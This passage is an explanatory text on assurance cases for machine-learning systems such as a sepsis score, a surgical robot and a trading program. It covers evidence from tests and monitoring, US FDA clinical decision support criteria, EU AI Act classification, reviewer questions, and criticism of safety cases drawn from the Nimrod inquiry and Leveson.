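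Before launch, the assurance case for a sepsis score depends mainly on tests, because a hospital can collect hundreds of cases to test it on. After launch, the test results become outdated, and monitoring gradually becomes the main evidence.

A surgical robot cannot rely on monitoring in this way. If it causes a serious injury in 1 in 1,000 operations and performs ten operations a week, the first injury will occur after about two years on average. Monitoring would reveal an excessive injury rate only after several patients had been injured. Tests cannot cover enough operations either, so the safety claim has to depend mainly on protection during the operation.

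For a trading program, fixed limits support the claim about losses. Backtests only weakly support a claim about profits, so the firm has to start with small positions and rely on monitoring to show whether the model still works.

### When US clinical software is a medical device

The law determines how much of this evidence an outside body will check. In the US, software that supports clinical decisions is generally a medical device unless it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on them, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version of 29 January 2026. To fall outside device law, the software must meet all four:

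1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a single test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

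Software that gives a single specific answer normally fails the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA softened this position in January 2026. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

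In one example from its guidance, the FDA says it would not enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA oversight. By analogy, a score that predicts sepsis within hours is probably a device too, especially if it uses continuous readings from bedside monitors. A surgical robot is a device in any case. The guidance is not binding, so a developer in doubt should ask the agency.

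### How the EU AI Act classes the three systems

Under the EU AI Act, a medical AI system is high-risk if it is either a medical device or a safety component of one and if device law requires an outside assessment. High-risk systems generally include surgical robots and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. A robot's runtime monitor would therefore be a safety component, but software that schedules operations normally would not.

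The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. They will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027, and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. A device already on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may affect public hospitals.

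The same regulation moved AI in machinery out of the main high-risk regime and into the machinery rules. MedTech Europe, an industry association, had wanted a single set of rules for medical devices too, but did not get it (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that some duties under the AI Act can be limited. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal to make device law the main framework.

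Annex III includes credit scoring of individuals but not trading, so trading programs are not high-risk under the Act.

| | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score | A medical device unless it meets all four criteria | High-risk if device law requires an outside assessment |
| Surgical robot | A medical device | High-risk, and also subject to device law |
| Trading program | The broker must have risk controls | Not high-risk, but the firm must follow RTS 6, including its annual self-assessment |

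The AI Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, but it does not require an assurance case by name. A system's legal class does not reliably show how dangerous the system is. A sepsis score that device law does not cover can still miss septic patients, and a trading program that is not classed as high-risk can still bankrupt a firm.

### Questions for whoever judges the case

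A reviewer can find most serious gaps by asking a few questions:

- Which patients, operations or market conditions does the claim leave out?
- Who set the target, and did they set it before seeing the results?
- Who chose the test data, and had the developers already seen them? The AI Clinician's published counts would fail this question.
- Which shifts did nobody test, and how likely are they?
- How many models, thresholds or strategies did the team try before it chose this one?
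- Which assumption would do the most damage if it were false, and who checks that it still holds?
- Is the tested version the one in use, and if not, does an approved change control plan cover the difference?
- What would trigger withdrawal, who can order it, and has that person rehearsed it?

The last question needs a specific answer, such as a sensitivity below 50% over 100 septic patients. If the team can't name any result that would make it withdraw the system, monitoring is of little use.

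### The criticism that safety cases invite bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years.

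Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. This bias can easily affect machine learning, because a team can choose the outcome definition, test period and threshold that make its model look best.

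Defenders of assurance cases reply that a team without a written case has the same bias, but gives critics no argument to examine. They propose that independent reviewers who gain nothing from approval should challenge the case, and that the case itself should record counter-arguments with the evidence that addresses each one. For the surgical robot, one entry might be that blood on the lens would obscure the images that both the controller and the monitor use. The entry stays open until the developer adds a sensor that works despite the blood, or shows in tests that the robot stops safely.

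Some evidence supports both remedies. The independent test of Epic's first sepsis model found much weaker performance than the company had reported. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research on it. Participants were less biased when asked how they would have judged the same study if it had reached the opposite result, but not when told to be fair. But they were students rather than engineers, and the experiment did not involve safety cases. Leveson points out that researchers had rarely measured whether safety cases work.

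Independent review can fail too. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had supported the work without properly reading the reports. Reviewers need enough time and expertise to repeat important tests, and the authority to refuse approval. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and understandable to the people operating the system. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.
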